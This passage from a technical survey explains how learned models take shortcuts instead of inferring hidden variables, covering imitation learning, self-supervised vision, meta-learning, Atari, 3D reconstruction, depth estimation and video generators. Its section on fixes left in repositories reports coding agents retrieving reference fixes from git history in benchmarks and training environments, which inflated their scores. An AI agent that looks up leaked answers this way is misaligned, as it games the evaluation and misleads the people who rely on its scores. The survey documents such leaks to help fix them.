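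Once the network takes over the driving, the light comes on only when the network itself brakes. The light is off at first, so the network does not brake, and the light stays off. The corridor display would keep working for a trained agent, but the light becomes useless as a cue as soon as the expert stops driving, even though the car is unchanged.

An agent can take the same shortcut without a light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that two consecutive observations often reveal the expert's last action. Since experts tend to continue what they are doing, a network can predict the next action well by repeating the last one. They call this the copycat problem.

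Suppose a recording at ten frames a second shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, then driving for 30 seconds. A network that repeats the last action is wrong once in 600 frames, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent. If the network were driving, the car would never leave the light. Recording at 30 frames a second would raise the network's accuracy to 99.94 per cent without getting the car to move.

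de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks with the same design saw the road from above, and one also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
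| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. Copying would explain this, but the experiment does not directly show that it was copying.

de Haan and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the leak themselves. They trained networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the expert's previous action. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted new recordings of the expert almost perfectly. With the previous action in view, however, they needed many more recordings to earn the same reward when they acted for themselves, or never reached it. In the game Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, but scored fewer points.

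Their fix identifies which inputs the agent should ignore. They trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it learned a policy for every subset. They then let it act with different subsets and used the total reward to choose between them. On the two control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. The method had to act in the environment to reject the leaked cue, because training on the recordings alone favoured using it.

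Switching inputs off works only if the leaked cue has its own input. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task so that each contained some of the previous action, the repaired agent earned less reward.

Wen and colleagues studied a case where the leak and the evidence cannot be separated in this way. They used six simulated robots and hid everything except the joint positions, so an agent has to infer how fast the joints are moving. It can do this by comparing two frames, but the same two frames also reveal the expert's last action.

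If an agent copies its past actions, another network should be able to predict each action accurately from the previous nine. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, that network's mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.00107 for those of the agent that saw two frames, so the agent was far more repetitive than the expert. The agent's actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots. One Walker2d imitator fell over because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah agents never started moving.

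The repair resembles the task scrubbing that Gerigk and colleagues later used on robots, except that the opponent here tries to recover the previous action from the network's features. However, the previous and next actions are often nearly the same, so hiding everything about the previous action would also hide what the agent should do next.

Wen and colleagues therefore tell the opponent the expert's next action aₜ as well as the features eₜ. The part of the network that produces the features is then trying to maximise

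H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which is the uncertainty that remains about the previous action once the next one is known. The features can keep whatever the two actions have in common, because the opponent already has that information. An additional penalty on the amount of information in the features discourages the network from using other irrelevant details.

The table gives the average reward per episode for behavioural cloning with one frame, with two frames and with the repair. The expert could see the full state.

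| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, repaired | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

A second frame helped on five of the six robots, so the agents got useful information from it besides the last action. The repair helped on all six, but Humanoid still earned less than a seventh of the expert's reward, which suggests that copying the last action was not its main problem.

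Accuracy on the recordings predicted these rewards poorly. On Hopper, using the opponent without the additional penalty raised the error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.00089 to 0.00948, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. A designer who chose between the two agents by testing them on new recordings would have picked the one with the lower reward.

Another solution, used by an existing method called DAgger, is to ask the expert for the right action in situations that the agent itself has reached. The last action there was the agent's own, so if it was a mistake, repeating it will not match the expert's advice. With 1,000 such questions, DAgger reached a reward of 2,170 on Walker2d, well above the repaired agent. DAgger requires an expert who is available to answer, while Wen and colleagues' method needs only the recordings. However, their method brought no significant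 improvement when the agents had to choose actions from images.

### Lens errors and answer options

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They showed it two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to choose which of eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. A person might do this by recognising a cat's ear and eye and concluding that the ear belongs above the eye. They hoped that the network would also have to learn about objects to solve the task.

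The researchers expected the network to use lines and textures that continued from one patch to the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch between patches and randomly shifted each one by up to seven pixels. But when they searched for patches that the network treated as similar, some matches came from the same position in different photographs, regardless of what the patches showed.

The cause was chromatic aberration, a lens error that focuses each colour slightly differently. In some cameras, it shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre. The separation between green and magenta at an edge therefore indicates where the patch was in the photograph. A network that locates both patches this way can work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

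To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of a single patch. On the 10 per cent of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the green–magenta differences, the error on the best 10 per cent rose to 0.321. That is still better than guessing the centre, perhaps because some content is a legitimate clue to position (sky tends to be at the top). Picking out the network's best images also makes it look more accurate.

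The first repair treats each pixel as a list of its red, green and blue values and multiplies it by the matrix

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ), where a = [−1, 2, −1]

Here I is the matrix that leaves a pixel unchanged, and the second term subtracts the part of the colour that lies along the green–magenta axis. Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and pure magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes the lighter grey (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). The other repair replaces two of the three colour channels in each patch with faint noise. With either repair, the network learned something useful about objects, and starting an object detector from it raised the detector's average precision from 39.8 to about 46 per cent.

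Both repairs also discard colours that could help the network recognise objects. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes a gentler repair that separates brightness from colour and blurs only the colour. This preserves broad areas of colour and sharp outlines, but weakens the thin fringes that reveal a patch's position.

RAVEN, a test of abstract reasoning, leaked its answers through its multiple-choice options. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last panel missing, and the solver has to infer the grid's rules and choose the missing panel from eight options. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* that a network could choose the right panel without seeing the grid far more often than the one in eight expected by chance.

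The designers made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles. A network can therefore choose the option with the most common value of each attribute without using the puzzle.

The repair makes the values equally common. It starts with the right answer and adds a copy with one change, for example a different shape. It then copies both, changing the size, and copies all four, changing the colour. Each shape, size and colour now appears in four of the eight options, so counting them no longer helps. On the repaired test, networks that saw only the options did about as well as guessing.

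### Fixes left in the repository

The same problem turned up in 2026 in benchmarks for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs. These benchmarks often use real bugs that have already been fixed. The agent receives a description of the bug and the program as it was before the fix, and automatic tests check whether its changes work. The agent should have to infer the cause from the code and how the program behaves.

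Programmers usually track their changes with git, a tool that stores earlier and later versions of a program together. If the designers restore the faulty version without deleting the later ones, the repair is still on the agent's computer, and the agent can find it with a routine command that lists past changes.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports this leak in the public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 tasks. When the researchers deleted the later versions, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 57.45 to 50.58 per cent, or about 50 fewer tasks solved. This was the largest effect they found.

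*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same leak in SWE-bench-Multilingual, where the preparation software deleted later versions of programs in Python but not in other languages. It removed the link to each program's online copy, but the later versions were still stored locally. Some task descriptions also included the reference number of the repair, which made it easier to find. The researchers tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after deleting the later versions. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

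A change of two points on 300 tasks could easily be chance, but none of the eight models scored higher after the clean-up. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that none would rise was one in 256. The drops in score probably understate how often the agents looked up the repair, since an agent that reads the answer to a task it could have solved anyway scores the same after the clean-up.

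A good programmer might also look through the history. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a security fault in a program called bluemonday. The description suggested that an earlier change had caused the fault, so the agent searched the history for the original fix before editing any code. The paper calls this a reasonable strategy and blames the benchmark. In ordinary work, though, the history would not yet contain the fix for a new fault, so success on the leaky task does not show that the agent could have diagnosed the fault.

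The paper closes the leak by copying the program at the faulty version and replacing its history with one that contains only that version. This also removes the older changes, which might have helped an agent find the cause legitimately. The clean-up in *Claw-SWE-Bench* deletes only what came after the faulty version, so an agent can still study how the program developed up to that point.

This leak inflates scores in a benchmark, and in training it can also teach the agent to look for the answer. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited the reinforcement learning environments they used to train groups of language-model agents. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one collection (19 per cent), an agent could reach the reference solution from inside the environment. An agent that copied it would have earned the same reward as one that found the fault, probably with less work.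 Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories to remove the solutions.

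## Narrow training sets: memorised tasks, fixed action sequences and recalled shapes

A coding agent can copy a fix only if the fix is somewhere in its environment. But if the training set is narrow enough, the agent's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can store the answers. This can happen when the hidden variable takes only a few values in training, or when each training item has the same value every time it appears.

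In the corridor with 100 levels, the control settings are only 100 yes-or-no facts, which a network with thousands of weights can easily store. The salad dressing bottle had hardly moved during training, so the robots that closed their grippers where it had been may also have stored a movement.

### Learning to adapt without using the examples

Meta-learning trains a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Each task comes with a few solved examples, and the system has to answer further questions about the same task. The hidden variable is whatever distinguishes one task from the others, and the examples are the evidence about it.

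*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that a system can do well on its training tasks without using the examples it is given for each one. In one experiment, each task concerns a single object, such as an aeroplane or a sofa. The system receives a greyscale picture of the object on a table and has to estimate how far the object is turned from its reference position, on a scale from 0 to 10. The designers chose a reference position for each object, and a picture of an unfamiliar object does not reveal it. For each object, the system gets 15 pictures with the right answers and then has to answer for 15 more.

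Suppose the object is an unfamiliar sofa and the scale covers a full turn. If a solved picture shows the sofa facing the camera with the answer 3, then the answer after a further quarter turn is 5.5. A system that makes this comparison has inferred the reference position, and it can do the same for any object whose orientation it can recognise.

Yin and colleagues used only 50 objects for training. A network can learn to recognise each object and store its reference position in the weights, and it can then work out the answer from a single picture. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises individual pictures, because the network is also right about new pictures of the 50 objects and fails only when the object is new.

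They define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0

D is the set of solved examples for the current task, x* is the new input, ŷ* is the system's prediction for it, and θ is the weights that the system brings to every task. As before, I is conditional mutual information. It is zero when the probability of each prediction, given x* and θ, does not depend on D. In the rotation task, replacing the 15 solved pictures with pictures of another object would not change the answers.

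The formula resembles the earlier condition for a shortcut that loses no accuracy in training, I(A*; Z | C) = 0, but it describes the trained system, while the earlier condition describes the training situations. The 50 objects meet the earlier condition because the picture identifies the object and each object has one reference position. A system can therefore memorise the positions without losing accuracy in training, but it need not. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training, some runs ended in memorisation and others in adaptation.

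Memorisation is harmless when the input alone also determines the right answer y* on new tasks. It is a problem when I(y*; D | x*) is much larger than I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ), that is, when the examples carry much more information about the right answer than the system uses.

Yin and colleagues tested two methods. MAML learns a set of starting weights and adjusts them slightly to fit each task's examples. A conditional neural process, or CNP, condenses the examples into a list of numbers and passes it to the part of the network that makes predictions. On 15 new objects, CNP had a mean squared error of 8.48, which is no better than the 8.33 that always answering 5 would give if the answers are spread evenly over the scale. MAML's error was 5.39. MAML can still learn something from a new task's examples because it always adjusts its weights to them, but memorisation leaves it with a poor starting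 point.

A simpler experiment shows that extra information can worsen performance. The task was to predict points on a wave from a few known points, and the waves in training had 20 possible heights. Both methods learned this easily. When the input also included a label for each wave's height, the networks relied on the label and stopped using the known points properly. In the test, the label was random, and CNP's error was about 0.9. A remedy described below reduced the error to about 0.1.

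### Mutually exclusive tasks

Many earlier meta-learning experiments avoided the problem because their designers made the tasks mutually exclusive, meaning that no single fixed function from inputs to answers could solve them all. The system therefore had to use evidence about which task it was facing.

The standard example uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each task contains 20 characters, numbered from 1 to 20, and the system sees one example of each with its number. The designers renumber the characters at random for every task, so the same character might be number 3 in one task and number 17 in the next. A network that ignores the examples can number a new picture correctly only one time in 20, on average. The picture alone gives no information about its number, so the examples have to supply all log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits.

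Yin and colleagues removed this protection by giving each character a permanent number, so a single function from pictures to numbers could solve every training task. MAML learned such a function, and was right 99.2 per cent of the time on the training tasks before adjusting its weights to a task's examples. With new characters, it was right 7.8 per cent of the time after adjusting its weights, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

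The original corridor task is mutually exclusive in the same sense, because no fixed rule from view to button works in both control settings.

Renumbering is not always possible. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) also induced memorisation by fixing the labels in Omniglot. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, they point out that shuffling labels does not work when the answer is a quantity. If the angles in the rotation task were shuffled, neighbouring orientations would no longer have neighbouring answers, leaving nothing to learn. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history, where a designer cannot assign drugs to symptoms at random. If the system can recognise its training patients from their symptoms, it can memorise what suits each of them and ignore the history, which it would need for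 a new patient.

### Making memorisation expensive

To discourage memorisation, Yin and colleagues penalise the network for storing information in its weights. They reason that solving every task from memory requires more stored information than working out each task from the examples.

They replace each weight with a random draw from a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the network learns. The training objective becomes the prediction error plus β times a penalty, and β sets how strongly the penalty counts. For each weight, the penalty is

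½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weight's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the weight is pure noise and stores no information. With the mean still at zero, the penalty is about 0.3 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 4.1 for a standard deviation of 0.01. Training therefore favours getting information from the examples, which carries no penalty, over storing it in precisely set weights. The penalty applies only to weights that aren't used in adapting to a task, so the rest of the network can still process the examples in a complicated way.

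The table compares both methods, with and without the penalty, on tasks not used in training. The character and photograph tasks have permanent labels.

| Test | Method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of new objects (mean squared error) | CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Rotation of new objects (mean squared error) | MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| 20 new characters, one example each (accuracy) | MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
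| 20 new characters, five examples each (accuracy) | MAML | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 new kinds of photograph, one example each (accuracy) | MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| 5 new kinds of photograph, five examples each (accuracy) | MAML | 41.6% | 53.8% |

In the test with 20 characters and one example each, the penalty also reduced MAML's accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation from 99.2 to 5 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The network no longer relied on memorised numbers and had to get them from the examples.

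Ordinary measures against overfitting helped much less. Weight decay, which discourages large weights everywhere in the network, only reduced CNP's error on the rotation task to 6.86.

The results are less impressive for photographs. With one example of each kind, simply picking the most similar example was right 41.1 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than MAML with the penalty. With five examples of each kind, MAML without the penalty was right only 21 per cent of the time on the training tasks before adaptation, about the rate for guessing among five kinds. It had therefore not memorised the labels as it had with one example. The penalty still improved its accuracy on new tasks by 12 percentage points, so some of the benefit must have come from something other than preventing memorisation.

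The penalty also needs careful tuning, because the network memorises if β is too small, and its weights cannot store enough to do the task if β is too large. Yin and colleagues chose β by testing on further tasks held out from training. They could not have used the training error, because in the rotation task the networks that memorised had a lower training error than those that adapted.

An earlier version of the penalty limited the information passing through one layer of the network instead of the information in the weights. It sometimes failed, probably because the network could work out the whole answer before that layer and pass on only the answer, which takes very little information. Pan and colleagues instead rewarded the network for forming different internal summaries of different tasks, which raised accuracy on Omniglot by about 36 per cent. Their reward encourages the network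 to process the examples, but it does not directly require the information it takes from them to be relevant to the answer.

MAML and CNP date from 2017 and 2018, and the networks in these experiments were small. But the tasks would reward memorisation in larger networks too, and larger networks have more room to store the answers.

### Atari games played from memory

An agent can also memorise what to do at each moment. Researchers often train and compare agents on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, using a simulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. Playing well should require an agent to work out from the screen what is happening in the game, including things a single image does not show, such as which way an enemy is moving.

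The original simulator made this unnecessary. The console had no source of randomness, so each game started the same way, and the same sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent that found a good sequence could repeat it without seeing the screen. A single image doesn't show how the enemies are moving, but their movements at each step of a fixed sequence are always the same, like the controls in the corridor that never swap.

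*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute, built to exploit the environment's lack of randomness. The Brute keeps a tree of every history it has experienced and the reward that followed. It replays the best sequence it has found, occasionally trying a random action to look for a better one. The histories include the screen images, but these add no information because the actions determine them.

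The researchers introduced sticky actions to test whether an agent depends on exact repetition. At each step, the simulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability ς, set to 0.25, and repeats the previous action. A fixed sequence that changes action ten times has a 5.6 per cent chance (0.75¹⁰) of running exactly as planned. An agent that watches the screen can see that its last move went on too long and adjust.

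The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play. DQN is an agent that uses a neural network to estimate future reward from the screen.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
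| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by more than 95 per cent in Asterix and about 90 per cent in Space Invaders, while DQN's fell by 11 per cent in Asterix and did not fall in Space Invaders. Bellemare and colleagues had reported in 2015, using a different procedure, that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

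The Brute did badly in Freeway even without randomness. It has to find a good sequence before it can repeat one, and in some games random exploration seldom finds any. DQN trained on the same predictable games, where it did not have to respond to the screen. It learned to do so anyway, and its scores barely changed when the researchers made the games unpredictable.

Other agents did come to depend on the predictability. Machado and colleagues cite Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who compared two versions of an agent that evolves its neural network, one trained with random disturbances and one without. The version trained without them scored higher in predictable games, but its score fell much more when the researchers added small disturbances. Memorising was the better strategy in the original simulator, so selecting agents by their scores there would have favoured it.

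Another common precaution is to begin each game with a random number of idle steps. If that number can be anything from 0 to 30, there are 31 possible openings, and each leads to a completely predictable game. An agent could memorise 31 action sequences and use the first image to choose between them. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game, so memorising sequences works less well against them.

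*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced widely used software for training such agents, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent, Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. A small drop is weak evidence of memorisation, because even an agent that reacts perfectly to the screen has less control when the simulator sometimes ignores its chosen action. The Brute's collapse is much larger than this loss of control could explain, given how little the other agents' scores fell.

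The weakness is in the simulator, so better agents do not remove it. Any agent that trains and plays without added randomness can still score well by repeating a fixed sequence of actions.

### Shapes from a catalogue

Several kinds of network take one photograph of an object and produce a three-dimensional model of it. The photograph does not show the object's depth or its far side, so the network should have to infer them. It can infer the depth of the visible surfaces from shading, texture and perspective, and the far side from general knowledge of how the parts of objects fit together. It could instead recognise the kind of object and recall a similar shape from training.

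*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) compared three leading networks with two methods that can only recall. One sorts the training shapes into 500 groups, uses an image classifier to assign a photograph to one of them, and returns that group's average shape. The other finds the training shape that best matches the photograph and returns it unchanged.

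They used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D computer models in 55 classes, with 70 per cent of the shapes for training and 20 per cent for testing. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for shapes that do not overlap.

The search method had the highest mean and median scores and came first in 30 of the 55 classes. Its median was only 0.43, the score for two identical cubes offset by 40 per cent of their width. The method that returned average shapes did better than two of the three networks.

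Recall works this well because many test shapes closely resemble training shapes. For each test object, the researchers found the training shape that overlapped it most, which requires already knowing the correct shape. These training shapes scored much higher than any of the real methods. A network can therefore score well on this test without reconstructing anything.

Tatarchenko and colleagues go further and conclude that the networks mainly recognise objects instead of reconstructing them. They found that in most classes, a statistical test could not distinguish the networks' score distribution from that of the recall methods. This is suggestive, but two methods can make equally large errors for different reasons. The comparison shows that the benchmark does not require reconstruction, but it doesn't rule out that the networks do it.

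Changing the coordinates gives more direct evidence. In the usual set-up, the output chair always faces the same way, whatever the angle of the photograph, so a network can ignore the viewpoint and return a standard chair. The researchers retrained the methods to output each shape as seen from the camera, which makes recall harder because every view of an object needs a different output. The search method's score fell considerably, while the scores of two of the networks fell only slightly.

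In this version, the researchers also calculated an F-score, which combines how much of the predicted surface lay close to the true surface with how much of the true surface the prediction covered. On chairs, the Matryoshka network scored 0.27, the search method 0.20 and the most similar training shapes 0.23. On cabinets, the scores were 0.33, 0.23 and 0.27. A network that only returned the nearest training shape would be unlikely to beat the most similar ones, although one that averaged several shapes might, and the researchers had chosen the most similar shapes by volume rather than by surface. Matryoshka could apparently do more than look up a shape when its training encouraged this. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues also found that networks trained with the camera's coordinates did much better on unfamiliar classes of object.

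Later work shows that recall can also operate on parts of objects. *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021) attributes success on new classes to recombining local parts, such as a leg or a flat surface. Replacing the network with a search for the most similar parts in the training set still produced roughly correct shapes, though the search took three hours per shape, compared with about four seconds for the network. An agent with a large enough stock of parts can build objects it has never seen, so success on a new class does not rule out recall.

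How well recall compares with a trained network also depends on the input. *Detail Preserved Point Cloud Completion via Separated Feature Aggregation* (2020) studies networks that receive part of an object's surface in three dimensions and have to fill in the rest. With some of the geometry already in the input, two existing networks did much better than retrieving whole shapes from the training set, with average F-scores of 0.65 and 0.62 compared with 0.44.

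Tatarchenko and colleagues tested three networks from 2017 and 2018. Whether their finding applies to a newer model depends on that model's training set and how closely the test shapes resemble the shapes in it. If the training set is available, anyone can check this by repeating the search for the nearest training shape.

### Distance from a fixed camera

*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) examines MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance to everything in a single photograph. MonoDepth had trained on KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a camera fixed to a car. The images varied a great deal in what they showed but very little in how the camera was mounted.

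There are two simple ways to work out how far away a car is. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is its height in the image, the distance is

Z = f · H / h

This requires knowing how big cars are. The alternative uses the point where the car touches the road. If the camera is level at a height Y above flat ground, and that point is y pixels below the horizon, then

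Z = f · Y / y

This works for any object that stands on the road, familiar or not, but it requires knowing the camera's height and tilt. These are hidden variables in a single photograph, although the position of the horizon gives some evidence about the tilt. They hardly change in KITTI, so a network can store their usual values.

The researchers found out which method MonoDepth used by pasting cars from some images into others. When they changed both the size and the position of a car, as happens when a real car moves away, the estimated distance was about right. When they changed only its position, the estimate still changed with it, though it was somewhat too large and varied more. When they changed only its size, the estimate did not change.

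They then tested whether the network inferred the camera's tilt or assumed it was fixed. They cropped the images at different heights, which moves the horizon up or down as tilting the camera would. The network's estimate of the horizon would not move if it assumed a fixed tilt, and would move as far as the true horizon if it inferred the tilt correctly. MonoDepth's estimate moved 71 per cent as far as the true horizon. In the original images, where the horizon moves slightly as the car bounces, the figure was 60 per cent, though errors in measuring such small movements may partly explain the lower figure.

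MonoDepth therefore only partly infers the tilt. Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the camera is 1.5 metres above the road. A car 35 metres away meets the road 30 pixels below the horizon. If a bump moves the image by 10 pixels and the network corrects for only 6 of them, the remaining 4 pixels change its distance estimate to about 31 or 40 metres, depending on the direction.

Camera height could cause a larger error. If someone mounted the same camera on a lorry, 3 metres above the road, every object would touch the road twice as far below the horizon in the image. A network that still relied on a height of 1.5 metres would estimate every distance at half its true value. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test this, but they mention that understanding the network should help to predict the effect of a change in camera height.

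Vertical position is a reasonable cue to distance that people use too, and it let MonoDepth estimate the distance to black triangles that the researchers pasted onto the road. The network had more trouble detecting unfamiliar objects. It treated a pasted refrigerator and a pasted dog as flat road until the researchers added a dark shadow under each, like the shadows under cars in nearly all the training images.

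van Dijk and de Croon caution that they tested one network trained on one dataset. Their result is good evidence about what a fixed camera allows, but not about depth networks in general. If a model trains on images from cameras at many heights and angles, vertical position alone no longer determines the distance, and the model has to use other evidence.

### Video generators and the nearest training case

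Video generators make videos from a description or a few opening frames. Some researchers hope that these models will learn the laws of physics just by training on enough video. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that current models do learn physical principles this way, and gives the example of a Veo 3 video in which a basketball bounces down stairs with realistic gravity and momentum.

A realistic video is weak evidence that a model has learned a physical law if the training set contains many similar videos. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore trained video generators on simple simulated scenes, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. In one scene, a ball moves across the screen at a constant speed. The model is given the first three frames and must generate the rest. No single frame shows the ball's velocity,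 but a model can infer it by comparing frames, and the law is that this velocity stays the same.

After training on 3 million videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos with speeds and sizes inside the training range. The measuring method alone gave an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. For speeds and sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither increasing the data from 30,000 to 3 million videos nor using larger models reliably reduced this error. The results were similar for colliding balls and balls falling in a curve.

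Some of the mistakes suggest what the models had learned instead. Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and then tested it on a slow one. The ball sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames, apparently because the model was copying a training video of a ball going the other way. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. The researchers call this case-based generalisation, meaning that the model copies the training example closest to the new situation. In tests that set one feature against another, colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape.

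The models were accurate at speeds between the ones they had trained on, so they had not simply stored videos. They must also have inferred the velocity from the opening frames, at least within the training range. But they did not learn the general rule that the velocity stays the same whatever it is. Training on these videos did not favour this rule over one that works only for familiar speeds.

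The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept 10 of these for testing. As they increased the training set from 6 combinations to 60, the share of implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent.

These models were small and learned only from simulated shapes, whereas commercial generators train on huge collections of real video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three larger pretrained generators. They ran each model's generating process in reverse on real and simulated videos and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether a video was physically possible. An impossible video might show an object vanishing behind a screen.

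For the generator WAN, the classifier was right 81 per cent of the time on average. When it received the compressed video that goes into the model, it was right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, so the model's processing made the difference easier to detect. Esmati and colleagues also tested all three generators on the falling-ball videos of Kang and colleagues. From the generators' activity, they recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity nearly as well.

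This is evidence that generators represent more about physics than their videos show, but it does not contradict the earlier result. Kang and colleagues' models must have represented velocity too, or they could not have predicted familiar motions so accurately. A model can use velocity either to apply a law or to find the nearest training case. Esmati and colleagues say their classifiers do not show that a model represents physical laws.

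Even the best video generators still frequently break physical laws, according to *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026). *Principia* (2026) gives examples in which balls hover instead of falling and a spring pushes two blocks of different mass equally far. One generator correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling down faster than a hollow one. *LikePhys* (2025) found that models handle optical effects best and fluids worst. Error rates were 30 to 40 per cent for a running tap or a falling droplet, and often above 70 per cent for complex river flows.

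These tests do not show whether the models fail by imitating the nearest training case, because the testers did not control the training sets, and an error such as a hovering ball could have many causes. *Apple-π* (2026) comes closer to showing this by applying the same laws to simulated and real scenes. The models did worse on the real scenes, which suggests that what they had learned depended on how a scene looked. They also did worse when a different law began to apply partway through a scene, for example when a falling object hit something.

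*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) compares pretrained generators with two models trained from scratch on the same physical behaviour. The models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely, but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained generators could handle. The generators reproduced the physical laws to varying degrees. Their broad earlier training seems to have helped them apply what they learned beyond the examples.

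## Testing whether an agent infers the hidden variable

Kang and colleagues could work out what their video generators had learned because they had made all the training videos. Someone testing a finished agent often knows much less about its training, but can still withhold an input, rearrange the test situations, compare the agent with a perfect reasoner, or read and alter its internal activity. These methods test different things, and an agent can pass one by using a shortcut that another would reveal.

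### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a model that lacks the input the task is supposed to require. The tester trains it on the same task as the original agent and, as far as possible, with the same network and training method. In the corridor, the tester withholds the agent's vertical position, because only that shows whether a press moved the agent the expected way. Without it, no policy can succeed in more than half the episodes, because any series of presses that reaches the correct end with normal controls reaches the wrong end with swapped ones.

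If the blind model does about as well as the full one, the task doesn't require inferring the hidden variable, as the question-only models showed for EmbodiedQA. A particular agent may still infer it, just as DQN responded to the screen in Atari games it could have played from memory.

A low blind score is harder to interpret, because the withheld input may contain a cue as well as the evidence. If the tester blacks out the camera image in the painted corridor, the agent can see neither the wall colour nor its own position, so its score falls whichever one it was using.

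The baseline may also be badly trained, like Yamin and colleagues' memoryless network, which did worse than a blind guess. Comparing the other networks with that one makes their memory look more helpful than it was. A simple hand-written rule that ignores the hidden variable is a useful check on a trained baseline.

### Crossed tests

A crossed test reverses the pairing that a cue and a hidden variable had in training. The agent, the task and the scoring stay the same. In the corridor, the tester would put red walls in the episodes with normal controls and blue walls in the others.

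Exchanging the colours is more informative than repainting at random. After random repainting, an agent that follows the colour succeeds half the time, but so might an agent that is merely confused by the new walls. After an exchange, the agent that follows the colour always fails, while the confused agent still succeeds about half the time. Gerigk and colleagues made a similar distinction in their robot tests by counting attempts at the wrong task separately from other failures.

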